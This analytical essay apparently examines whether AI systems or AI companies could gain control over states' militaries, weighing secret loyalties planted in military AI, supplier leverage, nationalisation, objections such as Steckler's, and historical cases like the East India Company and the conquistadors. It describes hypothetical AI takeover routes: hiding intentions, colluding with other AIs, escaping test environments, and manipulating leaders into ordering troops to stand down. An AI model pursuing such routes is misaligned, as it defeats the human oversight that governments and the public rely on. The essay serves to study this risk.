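The other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them to do otherwise. This would deal with both open and secret loyalties. It seems a clear improvement within one country, at least while the law constrains the people in power. It is less clear what obeying the law would mean for exported weapons. A model that obeys American law might ignore a lawful order from the Polish government. Training the model to obey each buyer's law would avoid that problem, but the model would then help a dictator whose decrees count as law.

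Both rules would need a third party to check that companies comply, and foreign buyers would probably want a say in choosing it. In a reader comment on Cotra's article, Nate Sharpe suggested avoiding these trade-offs by preventing AI from matching human researchers at AI research.

### The engineers behind the machines

All of these plans assume that a small group can replace the people it used to need. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier question this assumption in *The AI Autocrat*, which Foreign Affairs published in October 2026. They begin by noting that a capable general or minister is useful to a dictator but also well placed to lead a coup, so dictators often appoint loyal mediocrities and end up with a badly run state.

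As Gunitsky explains, AI seems to let a ruler watch subordinates more closely or replace them. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Replacement has begun as well. The head of RT, a Russian state television network, has boasted that some of its presenters do not exist and therefore cannot be arrested. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of the federal government's operations within two years.

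A ruler who uses these systems no longer depends on thousands of unreliable officials, but does depend on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the systems. This group is much smaller but harder to watch, and its work is too technical for the ruler to judge. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and eventually sold the throne to the highest bidder. The engineers can decide which threats appear on the ruler's screen, and in a crisis they could side with a challenger and delay warnings by a few hours.

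There is some evidence that rulers feel this dependence. When computer specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the Kremlin gave them deferments from military service and subsidised their mortgages. It had to court the whole profession because it could not know which engineers it would need. Officials can also resist monitoring while the state still relies on them. In 2019, local governments in China began to roll back Zero Trust under pressure from the officials it monitored. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that cameras can identify a protester, but the regime still needs somebody to make the arrest, and that person can shirk or defect. Nagawa (2026) is more pessimistic in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, and expects autocrats to use AI to root out officials who leak, delay or refuse to cooperate.

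These views are compatible if monitoring works well against ordinary officials and badly against the engineers who run it. But a regime can pay a few hundred engineers extremely well and make them report on each other. The Russian case shows that a government feared losing its specialists, not that specialists turned against it. The argument also holds only while AI needs human maintenance, which it assumes will be true for the foreseeable future. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI would soon run itself. In that case, the ruler would no longer need the praetorians and would depend on the AI alone.

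### When the engineers are foreign

Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI, so they have to rent it. OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies subject to American law, will operate the giant data centre that the United Arab Emirates is building with OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. Gunitsky concludes that the US government would have partial control over the AI systems that guard a Gulf monarchy.

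The argument also applies well to suppliers of military software, but much less well to suppliers of ordinary weapons. A company that maintains a foreign army's targeting system can delay a warning or hide a target, as a disloyal engineer in the army's own country could. A manufacturer of artillery shells cannot influence what the customer sees, and the customer will notice at once if deliveries stop.

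Foreign suppliers also have different motives from local engineers. They usually cannot take power themselves, which has long been part of the appeal of foreign guards. If a company betrayed one government, its other customers would start looking for a replacement, so it has good reason to behave well. That reason disappears if the company can act against all its customers at once or no longer needs their money. A long record of reliable service is therefore weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, because a supplier waiting for such an opportunity would have one too.

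Gunitsky and Schneier's reasoning also applies to the plotters. An executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in weapons for ten countries would need engineers to create it, maintain it through each update and keep quiet. Any of them could tell one of the ten governments. The plot becomes much safer for the executive once AI can do this work, which is why Forethought worries most about companies whose leaders have already replaced their staff with loyal AI. Until then, ordinary employees are probably one of the better protections against a small group gaining control this way.

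### Whether a government would step in first

A government is unlikely to do nothing while a company becomes strong enough to threaten its army. In a comment on Cotra's article, a reader called Linch said that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch controlling the release of models and even the values that companies train into them.

Recent events give this objection some support. Anthropic released its Fable model on June 9, 2026, and three days later, as Schneier describes, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it. The company could not tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. The controls covered Anthropic's two most advanced models and lasted until June 30. People have also begun to discuss public ownership, though for other reasons. Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in August 2026 that the United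 States should nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them, so that their models could serve democratic values instead of profit.

The June order shows how quickly a government can act against a company that obeys the law. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. The government would find it harder to switch off a system that ran its air defences, and its dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year had shown how slowly the Pentagon could replace a supplier. It would also need to know that there was a problem, and it would have no warning of a secret loyalty or of a powerful model that the company never released. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the General Assembly that power was moving from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and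 in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*).

Even successful intervention could make another kind of coup easier. Nationalisation would transfer the best AI from an executive to a head of state, who already commands the army. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that a commander could use even perfectly aligned military AI to seize a country, because the AI would obey the commander. Few outsiders could prevent this, because much of the work is secret, legislatures often lack the access and skill to oversee it, and contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data about how the government uses their systems. Linch also considers nationalisation itself a concentration of power.

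If the American government took over the company, countries that import its military AI would be just as dependent as before, but the government would be the one able to cut them off. They might prefer this, since a government has treaties to honour and allies to keep. But the government would then control their military software as well as the largest arsenal in the world, and a group that later seized power in Washington would get both.

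## The case that the risk is overstated

Jake Steckler, an AI policy researcher who once commanded a US Army company, worries about AI agents that escape their test environments and hack companies, but he doubts that they could go on to seize power by force. As a commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms.

### Three routes to hard power

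Steckler begins with three preconditions. The AI would have to want hard power, it would have to be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and humans would have to be careless enough to let it. If it did want hard power, it could try to get it in three ways, or combine them:

- It could take over weapons that armies already own, most likely drones that the military had already handed over to AI.
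- It could build its own weapons, either in automated factories or with the help of people it had persuaded.
- It could get armies to stand down. It might threaten or win over leaders who then order their troops not to fight, or gain control of something so dangerous, such as America's nuclear weapons, that nobody dares to resist.

Steckler's main argument against the first route is the size of the US military. It has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. It operates thousands of combat aircraft, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is guarded, needs a crew and has no internet connection. Steckler says that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost nothing in his own company, not even the drones, even if it controlled the entire internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have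 human pilots and use narrow AI, not the general-purpose models that people fear. Somebody has to switch on a small drone before it flies, and a crew has to load a larger one onto a catapult.

An AI could therefore seize the arsenal only after the military had replaced much of it with technology that does not exist yet. Steckler expects this replacement to be very slow, because the military is slow to adopt better technology even when it is already available. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10, a 1970s attack aircraft, in 1986 and was still flying it decades later.

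Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles. But he argues that it would have to overcome all of them, which would take time, and that people would learn more about the dangers of AI in the meantime. He concludes that the worst scenarios are improbable by default.

Kaveh, a physicist who also writes science fiction, raises a similar objection to the idea that AIs could build their own arsenals. Kaveh thinks some writing on AI safety treats the physical world like a chessboard, where you can be sure that a much better player will beat you without knowing which moves they will make, even though an AI would have to prepare a global operation without anyone noticing. Kaveh is arguing against the prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030, which would require much more than gaining control over some countries' weapons. But an AI would have trouble keeping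 either plan secret, so it could probably build an arms industry only if a government wanted it to.

### What guards and crews cannot protect

An actor that supplies weapons for other people's wars would not need to capture the US military, the hardest target in the world. An importing country can guard every depot and still be unable to fight once its ammunition runs out. Suppose an army fires 3,000 shells a day, and its country makes 500 a day and has 300,000 in storage. If its foreign supplier stops deliveries, the army can keep firing at that rate for 120 days, or at half that rate for 300 days.

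This is a good reply to Steckler, but it makes the claim more modest, because control over supply gives less power than possessing the weapons. It also gives leverage only over countries that cannot make their own weapons or buy them elsewhere.

An AI cannot hack a helicopter pilot, but pilots go where their commanders send them and attack targets that somebody else has chosen. Kane and Chaudhry describe AI as already being at the heart of American warfighting because it helps choose those targets. Guards and crews also do little to block Steckler's third route, because an order to stand down requires no new equipment. Some officers would refuse such an order, but staying in barracks is much easier than attacking your own capital, so an AI would need less obedience to keep an army out of a fight than to start one.

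*Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* differs from Steckler on how disconnected armed forces are. Its premise is that decades of digitisation for speed and efficiency have made the country less resilient and may have created existential vulnerabilities. Both views could be right, because a helicopter with no internet connection may still depend on networked systems for spare parts, fuel deliveries and orders. An attack on those systems would ground the fleet over weeks instead of minutes, giving its owner time to work around the problem.

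### How quickly armies can change

Militaries may adopt new software faster than they gave up horses and floppy disks. In his longer Carnegie Endowment study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler grants that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale than autonomous drones. An army can update its planning software without building a factory or training pilots.

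War also speeds up procurement. According to the same study, Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and can now do it in as little as two weeks. One soldier explained that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That is sensible when a cheap drone crashes, but it would not protect an army from a drone that works perfectly until its maker wants it to fail. An army that approves new systems in two weeks is unlikely to find such a flaw beforehand. War could therefore make an army depend on a supplier when it has the least time to inspect what it buys. However, Ukraine's speed is mostly evidence about small, cheap systems, and much weaker evidence about how quickly a country could automate its fighter jets or warships.

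The bureaucracy that slows procurement delays dependence on AI, but it also makes that dependence harder to end. The department in Steckler's examples that took decades to get rid of its floppy disks might take just as long to get rid of an AI system it no longer trusted. The Pentagon's trouble with removing Claude suggests that software could also be slow to remove.

Military software can spread to armies that never bought it. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries can copy the logic of the publicly released models that underpin the Pentagon's systems without breaking into those systems. They do this by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This suggests that military AI could spread quickly and makes it less likely that a few suppliers would control it. A copy might inherit some of the original's hidden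 flaws, but the original developer could not switch it off or update it.

### People and organisations as the bottleneck

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make an argument about society as a whole that resembles Steckler's about armies. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will.

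Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give the example of medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly tend to ignore this delay. Others recognize it but take the discussion no further. Kapoor and his coauthors think the next question is how far institutions could safely shorten the trials.

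War may be an especially bad environment for AI. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI benefits from institutional conditions that may not exist in war, where complexity and uncertainty tend to frustrate ambitious plans for automation. An army has far fewer comparable cases to learn from than an online shop with millions of similar orders, and, unlike most of the shop's customers, the enemy is trying to fool it.

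Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If this gap persists, AI might take over weapons supply well before it can give good advice in a crisis. A manager can fairly easily check whether an AI found a cheaper source of explosives and booked a ship to carry them. It is much harder to check whether an enemy's exercise is really preparation for an attack, and a government might find out only when it is too late. But leaders can come to depend on bad advice if they think it is good, so the gap is a better argument against step 1, competence over long periods, than against step 3, dependence in crises.

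Armies could also come to depend on AI as much as they depend on electricity, even if AI spreads slowly and without any sudden leap in capability. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, even though both transformed society. Electricity took decades to spread through factories, and no modern army could now fight without it.

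An army that depends on AI does not necessarily depend on one supplier. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a country could change suppliers, which would weaken the case for this risk more than slow adoption does. They also favour defences beyond alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its developers intend. They want society to become more resilient, so that it can cope when some AI systems fail or people misuse them. For an army, that might mean keeping stocks of spare parts and practising fighting without its software.

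*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the 2025 essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on how fast armies can change. A better reply is that a sufficiently advanced AI, unlike a power station, might bargain with its customers and hide its intentions. Having several suppliers would give a country little protection if their AI systems secretly worked together.

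### Governments that do not want to lose control

Bureaucracies can slow automation unintentionally, and governments may also resist it deliberately. A government that loses its monopoly on force may soon lose office, so governments have a strong reason to stop AI companies and foreign suppliers from gaining final control over their weapons.

Recent events suggest that governments take this risk seriously. During its dispute with Anthropic, the US Department of Defense designated the company a supply chain risk. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026) treats the designation as a dangerous precedent for government control over AI companies. Whether or not the department was right, it was not quietly handing over control to a supplier. China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, according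 to Gunitsky's *We're all going to die?* (2026). A government with that view is unlikely to buy its targeting software from an American company.

Governments could also act together against an AI takeover, because it would remove every ruler from power. Between them, the great powers have spies, armies and control over the electricity that data centres need. One of them might even act alone. ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview with Shashank Joshi of The Economist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, discusses whether developing artificial general intelligence would make a pre-emptive strike on the United States more likely. Such a strike might stop a dangerous developer, but it could also start the kind of war that makes governments rush to automate.

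Strong states can also act on distrust much more easily than weak ones. A government that is losing a war may have to choose between drones with a possible back door and no drones, and many would reasonably take the drones. Even European countries, which are richer and safer, have found it difficult to replace American software they would rather not depend on.

Governments also have to agree on what the threat is. The Chinese minister was warning about American AI, and the natural response to a rival's AI is to build your own faster. Gunitsky notes that at about the same time, China's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping from their test environments. That danger is shared by everyone, which gives governments a reason to cooperate. If leaders worry mostly about rivals' AI, self-interest will push them to automate their armies, as it does in the takeover stories.

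State self-interest is therefore a strong reason to doubt that one company, or one AI, could openly gain control over the weapons of rival great powers. It is only a weak reason to doubt that each of those powers will automate its own forces and separately lose control of them. It does not protect against a president who uses loyal machines to stay in office, because that president would be using the state's own monopoly of force.

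### Which objections defeat the claim

None of these objections defeats the full claim by itself, although one would come close if it turned out to be true.

| Objection | Effect on the full claim |
|---|---|
| Most weapons have guards and crews and are offline | Rules out a quick seizure of a major power's arsenal, but not control through supply or advice |
| Armies and other organisations change slowly | Delays steps 2 and 3, and makes step 6 harder to avoid later |
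| Many capable models will remain available | Comes close to defeating it, unless the models work together |
| Governments distrust foreign suppliers | Narrows step 4 to allies and to states without an alternative |
| Many unlikely conditions must hold together | Makes it less likely, by an amount that nobody knows |

The last objection is difficult to judge. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily, in many different ways. If there are many ways, most of them could fail and the AI could still take over. A single event, such as a war between great powers, could also remove several obstacles at once by speeding up procurement, reducing inspections and making leaders more reliant on AI advice. Multiplying the chances of overcoming each obstacle as if they were independent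 would then make the risk look too small.

However, the same framework gives Steckler some support. If takeover is hard, an AI that wants power may do better to cooperate, because humans might shut it down after a failed attempt. Guards, crews and slow procurement could then deter some attempts they could not have defeated, provided that the AI judges its chances correctly. An overconfident AI might try anyway and do a lot of damage before it failed.

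Gunitsky warns against putting precise odds on such events. We know the distribution of outcomes for a lottery, but there are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate one, so a percentage can only express how confident somebody feels. Gunitsky is criticizing the high estimates from technology executives, but the point applies equally to Steckler's "improbable by default".

Together, the objections make it very unlikely that one AI or one company will control the armed forces of several major powers within the next few years. They are much less reassuring over twenty years, because most of them depend on how armies and markets work today. A ten-year delay would be very valuable if governments used it to keep alternative suppliers and learn how to inspect AI systems, but if they just bought more of the same software, the delay would only postpone the risk.

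### Fragile states

Small countries lack the numbers that protect the United States. A government with 8,000 soldiers might hold off a larger insurgency only because it has 300 drones, all of which run on one company's software. If the company withheld an update while the insurgents were advancing on the capital, the government might fall within weeks, even though all its rifles and trucks still worked.

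But the insurgents would then rule the country, not the company, and they might not owe the company anything. It is much easier to bring down a government than to control what comes next. The war with Iran suggests that even a superpower has trouble getting the political results it wants by force. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed there again, even with help from AI. Iran is much stronger than a fragile state, but the United States also has far more force than any software company.

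An actor might do better by keeping weak rulers in power, for example by supplying them with robot guards. Even then, controlling a dozen such countries would fall far short of extreme power concentration, which requires disempowering most of the world's people. China and India alone have more than a third of the world's population. The claim is therefore much more plausible if limited to fragile states, but it then describes a much smaller disaster, although one that could still kill a great many people.

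### Whether takeover stories are a distraction

Steckler also objects that stories about robot uprisings are likely to make officials and officers dismiss the subject of AI risk. He thinks badly controlled AI already poses large threats, especially in military settings.

Others share the concern that talk of future AI catastrophe distracts from present dangers. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, contrasts the debate about future doom with AI weapons that are killing people now. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, complains that the technology industry was too busy imagining doomsdays to pay attention to a real scare between nuclear powers. Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, has nearly the opposite worry, that the image of an all-seeing superintelligence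 directing swarms of drones distracts the Air Force from using AI for simple, tedious work.

O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticizes technology leaders for describing superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. This description could be harmful even if the danger is real, because a government that believed it might give a few companies the very dominance that people worried about concentrated power most want to prevent.

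It is hard to know how much distraction occurs. Biddle's example is a crisis between great powers that involved AI, which people who worry about takeovers also have good reason to care about. Steckler's own answer is that many safeguards would help with both kinds of danger. A human who must approve each use of force may catch a mistaken strike on a school, and can also refuse an attack proposed by a misaligned AI. Independent testing can find ordinary errors and some kinds of sabotage. Both safeguards are under pressure in the United States. Steckler notes in the Carnegie study that the Pentagon ordered a staff cut of nearly 74% at its testing office in May 2025, and Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, describes an "utter lack of oversight" in the defence secretary's plans for AI.

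Measures to prevent accidents only partly overlap with measures to prevent concentrated control. A test of whether a system can tell a tank from a bus will not reveal a secret loyalty. Sometimes the two aims conflict. A defence ministry that wanted to reduce accidental deaths might buy the single most accurate targeting system for its whole army and encourage its allies to do the same. If it also worried about concentrated control, it would buy a second system, even one that made more mistakes.

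## What history shows about arms suppliers and control of states

The English East India Company, a trading company that Elizabeth I chartered in 1600, was a private supplier of military force that gained control over many states, including some that were enemies of each other. It did this partly by conquest and partly through contracts that Indian rulers signed. This precedent weighs against the objections to the claim, which rest mostly on how armies and governments work today.

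### How the East India Company bound its customers

For its first 150 years, the English East India Company mainly bought goods such as cotton and silk from a few coastal settlements, and kept soldiers to guard them. By the 1740s the Mughal emperors had lost control of most of India, and provincial thrones often had more than one claimant. In the south, the Company and its French rival began lending troops to opposing claimants in return for land and trading privileges. The claimant backed by the English won the Carnatic, a region on the south-east coast, and spent the rest of his life in debt to the Company and its employees.

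In Bengal, one of India's richest provinces, the East India Company conspired with Mir Jafar, a commander in the ruler's army. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the Company had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar's troops hardly fought. The Company put him on the throne, replaced him three years later when he could not pay what he had promised, and brought him back when his successor turned against it. In 1765 it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which then paid for an army it could rent to Indian rulers.

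Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, turned these rentals into a system of subsidiary alliances. A ruler who signed one had to accept a permanent garrison of Company troops and pay for it. He could not negotiate with other states or employ other Europeans without the Company's consent. A Company official lived at his court, and the Company usually settled his disputes with his neighbours. In return, the Company promised to protect him.

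Hyderabad was the first state to sign a treaty of this kind, in 1798. Its ruler, the Nizam, had lost a war in 1795 against the neighbouring Marathas, a group of allied Hindu states, while the East India Company stayed out of it. He then relied on about 14,000 troops under French officers. Under the treaty he paid for 6,000 Company soldiers instead, and the Company surrounded and disarmed the French-led force. Within a few months, the Company was his only possible supplier of troops.

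The payments made these alliances very hard to leave. They were due in cash even after a bad harvest, and a ruler who fell behind might have to give up land, which left him less money for his own troops. In 1798 the Company raised the annual payment from Awadh, in northern India, to about 7.6 million rupees. Three years later it replaced the payment by taking roughly half of Awadh's territory, which brought in about 13.5 million rupees a year. It also made the ruler cut his own army.

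By 1805 Hyderabad, Mysore, Awadh, Baroda and the Peshwa of Pune, the nominal head of the Marathas, had all signed treaties with the East India Company, whose army had grown from around 18,000 men in 1763 to at least 150,000. The Peshwa signed after a rival Maratha chief drove him from his capital, because he needed the Company's troops to restore him. When he rebelled in 1817, the Company defeated him, abolished his office and annexed his lands. Most of the Rajput states of western India signed similar treaties at about the same time. More than 550 princely states still existed when British rule ended in 1947, although most were tiny and many had never had a garrison.

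Hyderabad and Pune had been enemies, and the Company bound them to itself one at a time, using each ruler's fear of the others. This is good evidence that a supplier can make several states dependent on it (step 4) without selling to both sides of a war at once. But the Company also had to fight several major wars against Mysore and the Marathas, and it took about sixty years from Plassey to dominate most of India.

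### How Parliament took control of the Company

The British government noticed the problem early. Parliament got a chance to intervene in 1772, when the East India Company was close to bankruptcy and asked for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general and council to run Bengal, and required the Company to show ministers its political correspondence. In 1784 another act condemned further conquest in India and set up a Board of Control that could overrule the Company's directors.

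Wellesley built his alliances fourteen years later. A letter took about six months to reach London from Calcutta, so he could act first and explain afterwards. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on Indian trade in 1813 and the rest of its commercial business in 1833. The Crown took over its territories and army in 1858, after a rebellion that began among the Company's Indian soldiers.

The home government regained control over the supplier, but it took 85 years. The Indian states remained bound, now to the Crown, and importers of military AI would likewise stay dependent if a government nationalised their supplier. The rebellion also showed that most of the Company's human soldiers could turn on it, a weakness that an AI supplier might not have.

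### Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors

Some outsiders have gained control much faster than the Company did. In 2020 Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, used three conquests from the early 1500s to argue that an AI could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. Two years later, he launched the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, so only about 1% of his army was Spanish. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean, and his enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did.

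Kokotajlo thinks better technology helped all three invaders but cannot explain their success, because their enemies could still kill them and often came close. The missing factor might be the skill in strategy and diplomacy they had gained from earlier conquests. Kokotajlo argues in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that conquest is largely a matter of persuading people to obey you. Each victory brings new allies for the next fight, so an invader can start with a small force. An AI might do the same by advising one group of humans against another until it became the real ruler.

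A common objection is that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. An article on the historian Matthew Restall in ICT, a news outlet that covers Indigenous peoples, lists contagious disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel among the causes of the Aztecs' defeat. The Incas were also suffering from a plague when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and fled the city, and that it killed Cortés's allies too. Plague played no part in Afonso's success.

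Not all historians give disease the main role. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight books on the conquests, including R. Alan Covey's history of the Incas. Covey plays down both disease and technology, and gives examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

The decisions of local allies are a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's argument. Dyck considers it misleading even to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. In Stefan Rinke's account, which Dyck also reviews, the Totonacs and Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards to pursue their own political goals, and the fall of Tenochtitlan was the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region. Publishers Weekly's review of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* similarly describes the conquest as in many ways a civil war.

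If so, tens of thousands of the empire's enemies defeated it, rather than Cortés with 500 men, and he came out in control. This makes his success less impressive militarily, but it hardly reassures a government considering help from an AI, because the Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons for their alliance and Spain still ended up ruling the region.

The conquistadors had only partial backing from powerful states during their conquests, so an escaped AI's lack of such backing is only a partial objection to comparing the two. Restall describes the conquistadors as free agents, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. But Kokotajlo grants that claiming to represent a great state may have helped Cortés and Pizarro get their audiences, and that Afonso had more support from home. A home state probably matters more after a conquest. Spain held Mexico for three centuries with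 a steady supply of ships, settlers and officials, and the East India Company relied on the Royal Navy to keep French fleets away. An AI company from a great power might have such backing, at least until its government turned against it.

### Whether arms buy obedience

Modern governments usually supply weapons to influence a country without trying to rule it. *Arms as Influence* (Sislin, 1994) examined 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to use arms to change a recipient's behaviour. Sislin tested sixteen possible explanations for success using logit analysis, a statistical method, and found that attempts were more likely to succeed when the United States offered promises or rewards, tried to change foreign policy, dealt with a civilian government or supplied more of the country's arms. Attempts also worked better in the first half of the Cold War, when the United States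 was generally more powerful.

The finding about the share of arms supports the idea that dependence gives a supplier leverage. But success in this study means a government changed one policy. A president might support a foreign war in return for fighter jets, but would be very unlikely to give up power for any number of them.

In a later study, Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li compared American military aid with recipients' behaviour between 1990 and 2004 and found that aid may not even secure much cooperation. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, governments that received aid cooperated less with the United States than governments that received none. Washington also tended to increase aid after a country became less cooperative and reduce it after a country became more cooperative, the opposite of using aid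 as a reward. The researchers attribute this to "reverse leverage", meaning that the United States may need a country's bases, oil or intelligence more than the country needs American weapons.

The United States may give more aid to countries that are already uncooperative, which would produce the same pattern. *Bang for the Buck?*, an earlier version of the study by Tessman and Sullivan, used several kinds of statistical model to address this, including one that corrects for countries not receiving aid at random. Such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check, so the study is better evidence that aid often fails to secure obedience than that it causes defiance.

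Weaker partners can also pressure their suppliers. *Arms for influence?* (Spindel, 2023) describes how a loyal ally can complain of mistreatment and make the supplier worry about what its other allies will think. In the 1960s, King Hussein of Jordan often mentioned to American officials that he might accept Soviet weapons. The officials worried so much about losing Jordan that they felt they had to arm it.

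Suppliers may have more leverage than they use. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?* (2026) argues that aid tends to influence partners most when it comes with conditions, but that Washington rarely sets them because it fears partners will turn to other powers. During the Cold War, many partners had no other power to turn to. Spindel cites the political scientist Victor Cha, who thinks the United States had "near total control" over its Asian allies then.

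The political scientist Stephen Biddle (2017) suggests that US influence over the armies it assists is also weak because their goals often differ from those of the United States, which struggles both to see what they do and to punish them for it. Military AI could remove the last two obstacles. A company whose software runs a customer's drones may be able to see every flight, and could disable a single unit without cutting off the whole army.

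These studies might miss some kinds of control. *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships* (Krause, 1991) distinguishes bargaining power from structural power, which is roughly the power to shape a client's options, and hegemonic power, which is roughly the power to shape what the client wants. A study that counts whether clients gave in to demands mostly measures bargaining power. It would show little influence for a supplier that never had to demand anything because its clients could not act without it.

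### Egypt and Turkey

On 18 July 1972, President Anwar Sadat announced that Egypt was ending the mission of its Soviet military advisers. The CIA (1972) estimated that Egypt had about 13,000 Soviet military personnel, including 6,500 in air and air defence units and 4,500 advisers. According to the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1972), Sadat mentioned disagreements with Moscow over the supply and control of Soviet weapons, and said he could not accept limits on Egypt's political decisions.

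The Soviet departure from Egypt was probably more complicated than a client throwing out its supplier. *Why Did Sadat Throw the Soviets Out of Egypt?* (Daigle, 2004) sets out competing explanations, including that Sadat wanted to remove an obstacle to another war with Israel. An article in History News Network argues that most of those who left belonged to Soviet combat units that Moscow already wanted to bring home. If so, Egypt did not force out a supplier that was determined to stay. Even so, thousands of troops and years of arms deliveries had not given Moscow control over Egyptian policy. Egypt went to war in October 1973 with largely Soviet weapons.

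Egypt also had a possible alternative supplier in the United States. A day after the announcement, an American diplomat in Cairo reported that it had "substantially" changed the setting for his coming meeting with an Egyptian official, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Interests Section in Egypt*. By the end of the decade, the United States had become Egypt's main arms supplier.

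Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, and the US Congress imposed an arms embargo the following year. Turkey became so short of equipment that it had to ask Libya for aircraft tyres, as Yetkin (2018) recalls in *Turkey's test on technology*. Turkey responded to the embargo by closing bases to American forces. Congress lifted the embargo in 1978 with Turkish troops still in Cyprus, where they remain today. Arming both Turkey and its rival Greece had not enabled the United States to prevent or reverse the invasion.

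The embargo also encouraged Turkey to make its own weapons. *The U.S. arms embargo of 1975--1978 and its effects* (Durmaz, 2014) reports that Turkey had almost no defence industry at the time but has a vibrant one now. Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) reports that Turkey cut the imported share of its equipment from 70% to 30%. That took decades, and some dependence remains. After Turkey bought a Russian air defence system, it held off activating it for fear of more sanctions and of losing Western aircraft. Turkey already had a large fleet of American F-16s, and switching to another fighter would have required expensive changes to its maintenance and logistics.

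### When supply became control

The East India Company's customers had divided elites and no other supplier. They also needed continuing service, and the Company had its own troops in their countries. The Soviet Union's relations with eastern Europe help to separate these conditions. It controlled several states there for four decades, but it had occupied most of them in the Second World War, so it did not gain that control by selling weapons.

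| Case | Other suppliers | Divided elite | Needed continuing service | Supplier's troops in the country | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad from 1798 | None after the French left | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lost control of its foreign policy |
| Hungary, 1956 | None willing to step in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Soviet army replaced the government |
| Yugoslavia, 1948 | The West, later | Mostly united | Yes | No | Broke with Moscow |
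| Egypt, 1972 | The United States, later | Mostly united | Yes | Yes | Soviet forces left |
| Turkey, 1975–78 | Other NATO countries | Mostly united over Cyprus | Yes | Some | Kept its troops in Cyprus |

All five states needed parts, training or troops from their supplier, so that need does not explain why only Hyderabad and Hungary lost control. Having the supplier's soldiers in the country was not enough either, since Egypt hosted Soviet forces and kept control. Hyderabad and Hungary differed most clearly from the others in that they had nobody else to turn to and their elites were divided. In Hyderabad, one of the Nizam's sons had led a revolt in 1795, and in Hungary some communists were ready to form a government under Soviet protection. In Egypt, Sadat had arrested his main rivals, several of whom had close ties to Moscow, a year before he sent the Soviet forces home.

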